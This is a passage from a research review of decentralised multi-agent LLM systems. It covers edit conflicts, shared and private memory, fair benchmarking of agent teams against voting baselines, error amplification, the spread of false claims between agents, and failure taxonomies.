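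In tests on maths, web research, financial analysis and assistance to users, CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and agents with unstructured communication. Larger teams and stronger models didn't always improve the results, so the effort of reaching agreement can outweigh its benefits.

### How an edit gets lost

Saving a file is a stateful action, and it can go wrong even if both agents do their jobs correctly. Suppose the draft company report gives the debt as $40 million and lists no lawsuits. The accounts agent needs to correct the debt to $52 million, and the news agent needs to add a lawsuit. Each reads the file, edits its own copy and saves the whole file.

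| Time | What happens | Debt in the file | Lawsuits in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Accounts agent reads the file | $40 million | 0 |
| 0:10 | News agent reads the file | $40 million | 0 |
| 2:00 | Accounts agent saves its copy | $52 million | 0 |
| 3:00 | News agent saves its copy | $40 million | 1 |

The news agent's copy still had the old debt figure, so saving it erased the correction. Both agents report success.

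If the accounts agent claims the file at 0:00, the news agent has to wait until 2:00 to read it. It then needs 2 minutes 50 seconds for its own work and finishes at 4:50 instead of 3:00. The file is correct, but the news agent spends 1 minute 50 seconds waiting.

With a synchronised commitment, both agents prepare their edits but save nothing until they agree. The accounts agent is ready at 2:00 and waits a minute for the news agent. Shortly after 3:00, they can save one version with both changes. This is faster in this case, but with more agents, they all have to wait for the slowest.

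Cursor's second scheme, which rejects a save if the file has changed, involves no waiting. But the news agent would learn of the conflict only at 3:00. If it started over, it would finish at 5:50.

A claim on the file that an agent plans to change doesn't prevent every conflict. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents on a live cluster of servers. One had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. The other had to create a trial copy of one of these services. It read the faulty version before the first agent repaired it, and made the copy after the first agent had listed what needed repair. The copy therefore kept the faulty software, although the agents had never changed the same thing. Lyu and colleagues repeated the task with several forms of coordination:

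| Method | Time | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks on everything read or changed | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Discard the work and retry after a conflict | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notify the affected agent | 32.8 s | Yes |

The locks saved no time because each agent held a lock the other needed, and the system had to restart one of them. Agents tend to read widely and think for minutes, so their locks block other agents for far longer than locks in an ordinary database do.

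The last row shows Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, which is unrelated to CoAct. It fixes an order for the agents at the start. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. CoAgent can also undo most changes that happened in the wrong order. It can't undo an email or a payment, so it holds those back until every earlier agent has finished.

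In 100 trials of ten tasks, CoAgent was on average 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 15% more tokens. In five trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly, but Lyu and colleagues had designed the tasks to cause conflicts. CoAgent also routes every action through a central program that controls the order in which changes take effect.

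### When a stored item is wrong

Neither a claim nor an agreed order ensures that the information itself is true. Suppose the accounts agent learns the false lesson that a newspaper's debt figures are reliable. The consequences depend on where it stores that lesson.

| Design | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common memory (G-Memory) | Every agent | Across tasks | Whoever manages the memory |
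| Private memory (DecentMem) | One agent | Across tasks | No deletion rule described |
| Shared log (DeLM) | Every agent on the task | One task | Nobody, but any agent can post a correction |

A shared memory exposes the most agents to an error, but deleting the error once removes it for all of them. In Hao and colleagues' example, G-Memory's manager also merges duplicates and turns past failures into warnings.

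DecentMem limits the direct damage from an error to one agent, but the error is hard to remove. A bad result lowers the weight of the agent's whole pool of old entries, not of the entry that caused it. Because the probability p of drawing on this pool never falls below 50%, an entry that remains among the closest matches has about a 97% chance or higher of being retrieved at least once in five similar steps. DecentMem's prompts ask a model to set aside misleading entries before use, which may catch the error, but the entry stays in the pool. This could affect safety if an old entry records a shortcut that skipped a check.

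Other agents can't read the false lesson, but they can receive the wrong debt figure it produces. Each agent also stores how the work continued with others, so the figure could end up in several private memories. Somebody would then have to search each memory to remove it.

An error in DeLM's log can spread quickly during a task, but it can't mislead agents on the next one because the log starts empty for each task. The web page for *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* calls the log "verified", but the current version of DeLM has no central checker, and agents may post usable results without running new checks. An agent that finds a mistake posts a FAIL entry, and the others should deal with any relevant FAIL before they submit. In 80.3% of runs, agents later copied a newer version of a file they had already taken from the log, so corrections seem to reach them.

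A shared log also helps because no agent can tone down another's warning. In one task, an agent under an orchestrator discovered that combining several database filters would give wrong results. The orchestrator treated this as a trade-off, and the attempt failed. In DeLM, a similar warning stayed in the log, and another agent took it into account when designing its solution. But a mistaken FAIL entry would also stay in the log and could steer the whole team away from a good approach.

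Four DeLM agents were three to four points less accurate than two on Terminal-Bench, and shared errors may explain the difference. Each of the four built less of its own solution and copied more from the others, which Mao and colleagues say allows a defect in one shared result to affect several submissions.

Agreement before action gives a team another chance to catch an error, but only if someone has different information.

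## Whether decentralised teams do better on tasks

Mao and colleagues found that two agents scored 11.6 percentage points higher than one on long command-line tasks. But two agents can do more work than one, and a single agent might have improved as much if it had done the same total amount of work. Researchers have to give the team and the single agent the same resources to find out whether the team's organisation helps.

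### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both sides of the comparison need the same model, tools and task instructions. They also need the same past examples, because these may explain AgentNet's one large lead over its rivals. Total computation should match too, so a team of three agents that make ten model calls each should be compared with a single agent that can make thirty.

Equalising what the agents can read is harder. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, rely on a proof by Ao and colleagues that if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, nobody can attribute a difference in scores to coordination alone. Dochkina's comparison has this problem because only Sequential let agents read each other's finished work.

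Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to avoid it by giving five coordination designs the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, prompt template and maximum length per answer, with web search turned off. They let total computation vary and reported how much each design used. The designs forecast 100 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. No difference between two designs was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A hundred questions may be too few to detect differences between designs that share a model and the same information, and many tests of decentralised systems are no larger.

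A comparison should also measure more than accuracy. A team that matches a single agent at three times the cost is usually the worse choice. A less obvious drawback is that messages take up space in the prompt, an effect Lelis and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) set out to measure in *RCWT*. If a prompt has a fixed maximum size, every token of discussion, shared notes or role instructions leaves one fewer for the task and the evidence. Duplicated work and errors are worth counting too, since two teams with the same score can fail for different reasons.

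### How extra computation can look like teamwork

Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer often improves accuracy. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts share some mistakes. Since this method requires no communication or division of labour, a team of five agents that beats a single attempt may do so only because it makes more attempts.

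Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, give figures that show the problem. They ran GPT-5 on 168 software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite:

| Method | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9% | $15 |
| DyLAN, a team with different roles | 56.0% | $227 |
| Five attempts and a vote | 57.1% | $286 |

The team scored 12 points higher than a single attempt, but no higher than a vote among five attempts without any organisation. These results therefore don't show that the team's roles or discussions helped, though a developer might still prefer the team because it was somewhat cheaper than the vote.

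The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a similar finding by Tran and Kiela, who compared single agents and teams on questions that take several steps of reasoning. When both used the same amount of computation, most of the teams' apparent advantage disappeared, though there were important exceptions.

Debate can also fail to help when people judge the results. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) took 44 meta-analyses in economics and asked each paper's authors to rank three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. The rankers didn't know which was which. Havranek and Irsova conclude that debate probably doesn't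 improve feedback, at least on this kind of paper. They registered the design in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the rankings.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. The 2026 version of their study covers 260 configurations: nine models with five designs on four benchmarks, and eight models with the same designs on two more. Their decentralised team has three agents that debate for three rounds and then vote.

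The benchmarks are Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst), BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages), Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools), SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft). The table shows average scores and the relative change from single agents to decentralised teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Decentralised | Relative change | Centralised |
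|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 60.9% | +74.5% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | 31.9% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 49.4% | −5.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 32.2% | −6.5% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | −41.5% | 28.2% |

Decentralised teams averaged 46.1% across the six benchmarks, weighted equally, compared with 45.5% for single agents and 43.9% for centralised teams. Decentralised teams beat centralised ones on four of the six, but by at most five points. The choice between a team and a single agent mattered far more, and the better option depended on the task.

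Finance questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read official filings while another searches the news and a third looks at the company's operations. A single agent does these things in turn, and in one example from Kim and colleagues' logs, it didn't search widely enough.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the grid and crafts the wall. Two more agents have nothing useful to do, and their messages use up a limited budget, which leaves less for tracking the inventory and the order of the steps.

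Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and suggest that teams stop helping above about 0.40. This threshold is unconvincing because Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have nearly the same score, yet teams had their largest gain on Finance Agent and their largest loss on PlanCraft. The score also partly reflects how much performance on each benchmark fell under multi-agent coordination, so using it to explain that fall is circular. Whether the work divides into independent parts explains the results better.

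Most of the gain on Finance Agent didn't require communication. Independent agents, whose answers the system merely joins together, scored about 55%, which is 57% higher than the single agent's score. Debate added roughly six percentage points. The benchmark marks answers against a list of expected points, so three joined answers may score well because they cover more of those points. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each question has one correct answer, independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent.

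### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total budget at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this:

| Measure | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
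| Duplicated work (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Successes per 1,000 tokens | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The last row can't be correct as written, since a system that used 4,800 tokens per attempt and always succeeded would have only 0.2 successes per 1,000 tokens. If the ratios between the designs are right, though, decentralised teams used about 2.9 times as many tokens as single agents. The settings also allow a single agent ten passes through its loop, but allow a team of three 27 passes in total, with three per agent in each of three rounds. Some of the improvement on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because any extra computation should have helped the teams.

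Decentralised agents duplicated the most work. This isn't always wasteful, since two agents checking the same debt figure may catch a mistake. The paper defines duplication in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents did, so the duplication score of 0.50 doesn't necessarily mean they did half the work twice.

Larger teams would need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

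turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. But they fitted it to averages for designs with at most four agents, and those designs also differed in who communicated with whom. It is a rough warning about cost more than a law.

### Two measures of error

Error amplification compares a team's errors with a single agent's. Kim and colleagues measure it at two levels, and the results differ so much that quoting one without its level is misleading.

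The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates:

task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

On PlanCraft, decentralised teams failed 66.8% of the time and single agents 43.2%, a ratio of 1.55. On Finance Agent the ratio is 0.60, so teams failed less often than single agents. Kim and colleagues put the overall ratios at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their table of coordination measures give slightly lower ratios, 1.18 for independent agents and 0.98 for decentralised teams.

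The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Factual errors rose by only 4.6% for independent agents and fell by an average of 22.7% for the other three designs, so the 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes.

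It isn't clear exactly what the trace-level measure captures. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them, yet they have the highest amplification. The paper doesn't give a formula that would explain this. The rates of particular kinds of error are easier to interpret:

| Error | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
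| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Missing context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Peers that read each other's work caught many of the errors that independent agents missed, and an orchestrator caught slightly more. Hybrid teams, which combined both arrangements, didn't get the benefits of both. They had coordination failures 12.4% of the time, probably because messages and instructions could conflict in more ways.

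Trace-level error amplification did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors (p = 0.658). They suggest that turns and efficiency explain the differences better. But they use a single value of each measure for each design across all benchmarks. With only five designs, a regression can't reliably separate the effect of amplification from those of turns, messages or duplicated work. Amplification did seem to matter more on tasks where single agents already did well (p = 0.022), so the results don't rule out an effect.

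### When a single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues' best-known rule is that adding agents tends to lower performance if a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A good agent makes fewer errors for its peers to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

They call this their most robust finding, but their checks support it less strongly than that. One coefficient remains significant in every check (p = 0.004 in the strictest), but it shows only that all designs do better on tasks where single agents do well. The coefficient that tests the rule measures whether the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves. It is no longer significant once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105).

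The rule correctly predicted whether any team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The pattern is weaker for decentralised teams alone. When the single agent scored below 45%, they beat it in five of nine cases, tied in two and lost in two. When it scored 45% or above, they lost in six of seven. Some of this is probably luck, because a single agent that scores badly on 20 tasks has often been unlucky, and other designs are then likely to look better.

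Kim and colleagues also claim that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. However, decentralised teams improved on Workbench, which has the most tools. The claim is based on a negative interaction between efficiency and the number of tools. Single agents are the most efficient design, so by itself this result suggests that their advantage shrinks as tools are added. The interaction also loses significance in the stricter analysis (p = 0.205).

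The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations it hasn't seen. A regression using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%, so measures of coordination add very little. In an earlier version of the analysis by Kim and colleagues, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, the regression explained 52%. They report that it picks the best design for 87% of held-out configurations. That result applies to new combinations on familiar benchmarks, and they acknowledge that predicting scores on a new benchmark remains difficult.

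### Newer models and other kinds of decentralisation

Most of the models in the main study date from 2025. Kim and colleagues also ran three models from late 2025 on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

Decentralised teams beat single agents with all three models on this benchmark, so the advantage had not yet disappeared as models improved. But with 100 tasks per result, only the 14-point gain with Gemini 3 Pro is clearly larger than chance would easily produce. For each model, the regression wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best. With Gemini 3 Flash, decentralised teams tied with the single agent on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (80%) and did slightly worse on 20 from Terminal-Bench (55%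 against 60%).

Small samples also seriously limit the main study. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed only 20 tasks per configuration, and a single score typically has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Averages over several models are more reliable, but most differences between individual teams mean little.

The larger limit is that Kim and colleagues tested a form of decentralisation in which peer agents debate on a fixed schedule. These agents don't forward tasks as AgentNet's do, claim jobs from a list as DeLM's do, or retain experience, and the links between them never change. The debate team's poor results on Terminal-Bench are compatible with DeLM's good results on a later version of the benchmark, where DeLM's agents had longer tasks, a newer model and a shared log.

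### Automatically designed teams against a simple vote

A team designed by a program for the task might do better than a fixed debate. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design or adjust teams automatically, including AFlow and DyLAN. They compared each system with a vote over five attempts by a single model, using four models and four existing benchmarks. Most results are averages of three runs.

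They conclude that the vote consistently did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On BrowseComp-Plus, for instance, GPT-5 scored 83.9% with a vote that cost $67, while MAS-Zero, which redesigns its team for every question, scored 71.6% and cost $1,370.

"Consistently" overstates the results, however. On very hard maths problems, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with a vote ($116), 35.5% with DyLAN ($115) and 37.6% with MAS-Orchestra ($147). On a set of science questions, DyLAN beat the vote with two of the four models and cost less. The comparison also slightly favours the vote, because the figures for the single-model methods are the best from several sets of runs, which tends to select lucky results. Jwalapuram and colleagues also cut another system, ADAS, from 30 rounds of search to between 5 and 15 on several benchmarks with GPT-5 because of the expense.

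Their inspection of the teams is stronger evidence against these systems than the scores are. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions, so they usually had nothing to discuss. Replacing its expert roles with four identical assistants changed accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. Seven of AFlow's 14 workflows consisted only of asking the same question three times and combining the answers, and four of those seven did worse than the ordinary vote. MAS-Zero's final judge tended to pick the first answers it read and rarely chose those from later rounds of redesign.

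All six systems have a central coordinator or designer, so the study provides evidence against current methods of automatic design but little evidence about peers that organise themselves.

### The case for teams

The same paper also contains a strong counterargument in favour of multi-agent systems. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a benchmark called SMFR, whose questions can be divided into parts. Each question contains tables of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The system has to find, for example, which investor could have bought a share earliest and still reached a 1% profit. It can do the calculation for each investor separately until the final comparison.

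They also designed a team by hand. One agent reads the question and identifies the investors and targets, another finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. An ordinary program hands out the work, runs the calculations for different investors in parallel and picks the winner. These are the results with GPT-5:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.5% | $147 |
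| Five attempts and a vote | 57.0% | $478 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| Team designed by hand | 96.5% | $555 |

A gain of nearly 40 points is far too large to be chance, and extra computation can't explain it because the cost rose by only 16%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, the hand-designed team raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1%. It made almost no difference with GPT-4o, which made too many mistakes finding and calculating figures.

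The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork. The designers knew exactly how the questions worked, and their program made the final comparison without a language model. A single agent with the same instructions and program might have improved almost as much. The result shows that a good division of labour helps on a familiar task, but that division was fixed and centrally coordinated, so the result gives little support to decentralised or evolving teams.

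Another argument for teams is that they can combine different models. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) argues that no model is best at everything, so models that coordinate over several turns can make up for each other's weaknesses. The six automatic systems did not test this, because each ran on one model at a time. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed decentralised teams scored an average of two points more than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 points less. Weak members therefore seem to harm decentralised teams less than centralised ones, although most of the mixed teams used a single company's models, which may have similar weaknesses.

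Some evidence also supports changing the organisation as needed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares single agents, fixed teams and evolving teams using the same tools, answer format and accounting of costs. It finds that adding agents brings limited improvement, but that workflows the system generates as it runs give better results. This conflicts with Jwalapuram and colleagues' mostly negative results for automatic design, though the difference may depend on the systems and tasks in each study.

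### Benchmarks that require coordination

In most of these benchmarks, one agent can do the whole task. They can show whether using a team is worthwhile, but a poor result could mean either that the agents coordinated badly or that a team wasn't useful for the task.

Even benchmarks with long tasks can be less demanding in practice than they appear. Jwalapuram and colleagues chose BrowseComp-Plus because it should require a long search, but in their tests a system called MaAS scored about 82% with GPT-5 while making an average of only 1.4 model calls per question, so the benchmark can't have required much searching in their setup. They also describe agents in SMFR as searching more than 50,000 tokens of material, but estimate the average question at about 4,300 tokens, which one agent can easily read. SMFR mainly tests whether a system can organise a long calculation.

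A better test makes the agents depend on each other. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov mention a benchmark based on Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Hanabi requires coordination because a single agent that could see every card would be playing a different, much easier game. Language-model agents did well on the benchmark when all the players knew the relevant facts, but struggled when they had to work out what others knew or intended.

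Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs Fail to Explore Each Other*, tested whether agents can learn what the others are good at by interacting with them, which peer routing depends on. Current models did this poorly, often making short-sighted choices and settling into polarised patterns of interaction. This led to worse results than a better choice of partners would have. AgentNet's routers could have the same problem, which Symphony-Coord's bonus for uncertain agents is meant to address.

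*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a statistical test of whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. The test could detect influence between agents that a task score would miss, but a closely connected group can still agree on a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, questions whether many existing systems should count as multi-agent, because their agents have little autonomy and hardly interact.

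The most useful tests of decentralised teams would give each agent information or permissions that the others lack. Researchers could then compare a team of peers with an orchestrated team under the same token limit, and with agents that can't communicate. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* comes close, since it gives each agent different facts and compares self-organised groups with a designed hub.

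To separate the effects of decentralisation and evolution, a study would need at least four teams: fixed and evolving versions of both a centralised and a decentralised team, all with the same model, budget and past tasks. If only the evolving decentralised team improved, researchers could attribute the gain to the combination of decentralisation and evolution. The comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Jwalapuram and colleagues each lack at least one of these teams.

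## How errors and faulty agents affect the group

Kim and colleagues found that peers and orchestrators both catch errors that independent agents miss. The number they catch depends on which agents see a claim, what they can compare it with, and whether they would have made the same mistake.

### One wrong figure in three topologies

Suppose the accounts agent misreads a table and reports a company's debt as $40 million instead of $52 million.

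In a chain, an agent that records the wrong figure for a company's debt passes its notes to the news agent, which adds the company's lawsuits and passes everything to the writer. Each later agent can catch the mistake only if it has something to compare the figure with, and the writer may see only "debt: $40 million". The other agents can't outvote the wrong figure because only one agent looked it up. If the news agent adds that the company has little debt, that claim will need correcting as well as the number.

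In a star network, the figure goes to the orchestrator, which can order a second check before any other agent sees it. If the orchestrator misses the error, it may include the figure in its instructions to the other workers, which then have little reason to question it.

In a peer network, the news agent and the writer both see the accounts agent's wrong figure at once, and either can object to it or copy it. If the news agent repeats the figure, the writer then reads it from two sources that look independent. If the accounts agent later discovers its mistake, the other two may outvote it.

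Nechepurenko and Shuvalov saw similar failures in their forecasting experiment. In one sequential pipeline, later agents turned earlier evidence into a confident probability without checking that the evidence had any substance. In a team whose members criticised each other's forecasts, pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose the report has five parts and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. All five are right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the report has an error 41% of the time. If the team checks each part, the chance of an error in the finished report is

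1 − (1 − *em*)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of parts, *e* is the chance that a part starts out wrong, and *m* is the chance that every check misses the error.

| Checks on each part | Chance that all miss (*m*) | Report has an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41% |
| One checker that catches 70% of errors | 30% | 14% |
| Two peers that each catch 40%, with independent misses | 36% | 17% |
| Two peers that each catch 40% and miss the same errors | 60% | 27% |
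| Three peers that each catch 40%, with independent misses | 21.6% | 10% |

Three mediocre peers can therefore catch more errors than one good checker, but only if they miss different errors. If they all miss the same ones, adding the third leaves the figure at 27%.

Most real groups probably fall somewhere in between. For two peers that each catch a share *c* of errors,

*m* = (1 − *c*)² + *r* · *c*(1 − *c*),

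where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With *c* at 40% and *r* at 0.5, the report has an error 22% of the time. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, likewise allows for correlated errors when deriving limits on what redundant checks can achieve.

The model assumes that every error a checker catches is repaired correctly, and that checkers never damage correct parts. Even rare damage matters, because most parts start out correct. If the checker that catches 70% of errors also spoils 2% of the correct parts, the failure rate rises from 14% to 22%.

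### Why peers may miss the same errors

Agents that run on one model share its training, so they are likely to share its misconceptions. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain line in the accounts includes all of a company's debt, a second copy will probably make the same mistake. Giving one copy the role of "sceptical auditor" may make it check more carefully, but gives it no new knowledge. Agents often read the same documents too.

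The evidence on shared models is only suggestive. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often failed to recover from mistakes. They suggest that agents sharing a model coordinate easily but don't challenge each other's wrong assumptions. The study counted kinds of failure, not how often two agents miss the same error, so it can't give a value for *r*.

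Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six kinds of team on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They inserted a factual error into either the input that all the agents shared or the input to one agent, and compared the results with runs without the inserted error. Averaged over the six kinds of team, the error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

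Teams using the largest of the three models, Qwen3.5-122B, had the highest accuracy in every design when there were no errors, but they still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

Outside evidence helped in both studies. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve documents cut failures on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to one well-chosen agent in each team, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens.

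### How a claim spreads from round to round

The checking model leaves out repeated exchanges, in which agents can copy an error from each other. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of contagion for this purpose. They follow one false claim and say that an agent has adopted it if the agent states the claim or relies on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

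sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The product runs over the agents whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that a message from an agent with the false claim passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into teams with different topologies and fitted both rates to the results:

| Topology | β | δ | Agents with the claim at the end |
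|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Peer network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A single message was least persuasive in the peer network, but each agent there reads many messages. If one agent in a group of three starts with the false claim, then at the peer network's rates the probability that each of the others has adopted it is 37% after one round and 64% after two. In a group of ten at the same rates, the probability after two rounds is 87%, because agents misled in the first round help to mislead the rest.

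Xie and colleagues derive a condition for early growth:

βρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of links. It is *n* − 1 if *n* agents are all linked to one another, and √*k* for an orchestrator with two-way links to *k* workers. With ten workers, it is 9 in a peer network and about 3.2 in a star. The condition is of limited use for ranking these topologies, because the fitted δ is so close to zero that almost any loop of links satisfies it. If the links in a chain run only one way, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts no early growth even though a false claim can still spread down the whole chain.

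Correct agents also can't outvote a false claim in the model. An agent with one misled neighbour and eight correct ones is as likely to be misled as an agent whose only neighbour is misled. The model therefore describes copying better than debate, where agents can compare reasons. Xie and colleagues stopped the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs by adding a layer that checks claims as they pass between agents, without changing the links between them.

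### What failed runs have in common

Inserted errors show what can happen, while records of ordinary runs show what usually goes wrong. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted such failures into a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- Problems of system design, such as disobeying the task's instructions or losing the conversation history.
- Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or withholding information.
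- Problems of verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces (records of complete runs) and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model judge to label many more traces. Repairs such as clearer role instructions and changes to how the agents were organised helped somewhat but left many failures.

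MAST is little help in choosing the best topology. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure modes, such as losing the shared history, don't arise if each agent keeps its own records. MAST also omits problems that agents with private records do have, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need, and this is a serious gap for anyone applying it to peer routing.

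Its labels are still useful for distinguishing failed runs from successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to runs of an investigating agent with more recent models. The failure mode with the largest gap between failed and successful runs was approving an erroneous result. The agent did this in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

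Pitre and colleagues concentrate on communication. Their taxonomy, from October 2026, has six broad categories and 24 narrower ones, and is based on 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with the wrong answer. Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. Of the errors they described before seeing the taxonomy, 93.4% fitted one of its narrower categories.

Failures to recover or correct mistakes occurred in 94.9% of the failed debates. This is less informative than it sounds, since a debate that makes a mistake and ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A more useful comparison adds 500 successful debates, with labels from a model that wasn't told the outcome:

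| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Failing to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made about as many reasoning mistakes as failed ones, but were much better at correcting them. Many failures began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

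Pitre and colleagues stress that debate tends to preserve the majority's answer. When the majority started out wrong, it stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time. A correct minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in only 5.8%. But debate did more good than harm overall. The majority was right in 39% of cases at the start and 56% at the end, and when it started out right, it lost the correct answer only 9% of the time. Accuracy rose on five of the six datasets and fell on ethical judgements, from 70.5% to 61.5%. Some of the improvement probably comes from evidence the agents gathered during the debate, especially on the medical questions, where the majority started out right only 7% of the time.

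Pitre and colleagues provide some evidence about topology, because they changed one design choice at a time on the same questions. Failures didn't fall significantly when they added a hierarchy, assigned explicit roles or increased the group from three agents to seven, although the hierarchy made groups switch answers less often. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. The agents were open models of modest size debating one another, so the results may not apply to agents that coordinate through files or pass tasks to one another.

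### Faulty agents in different structures

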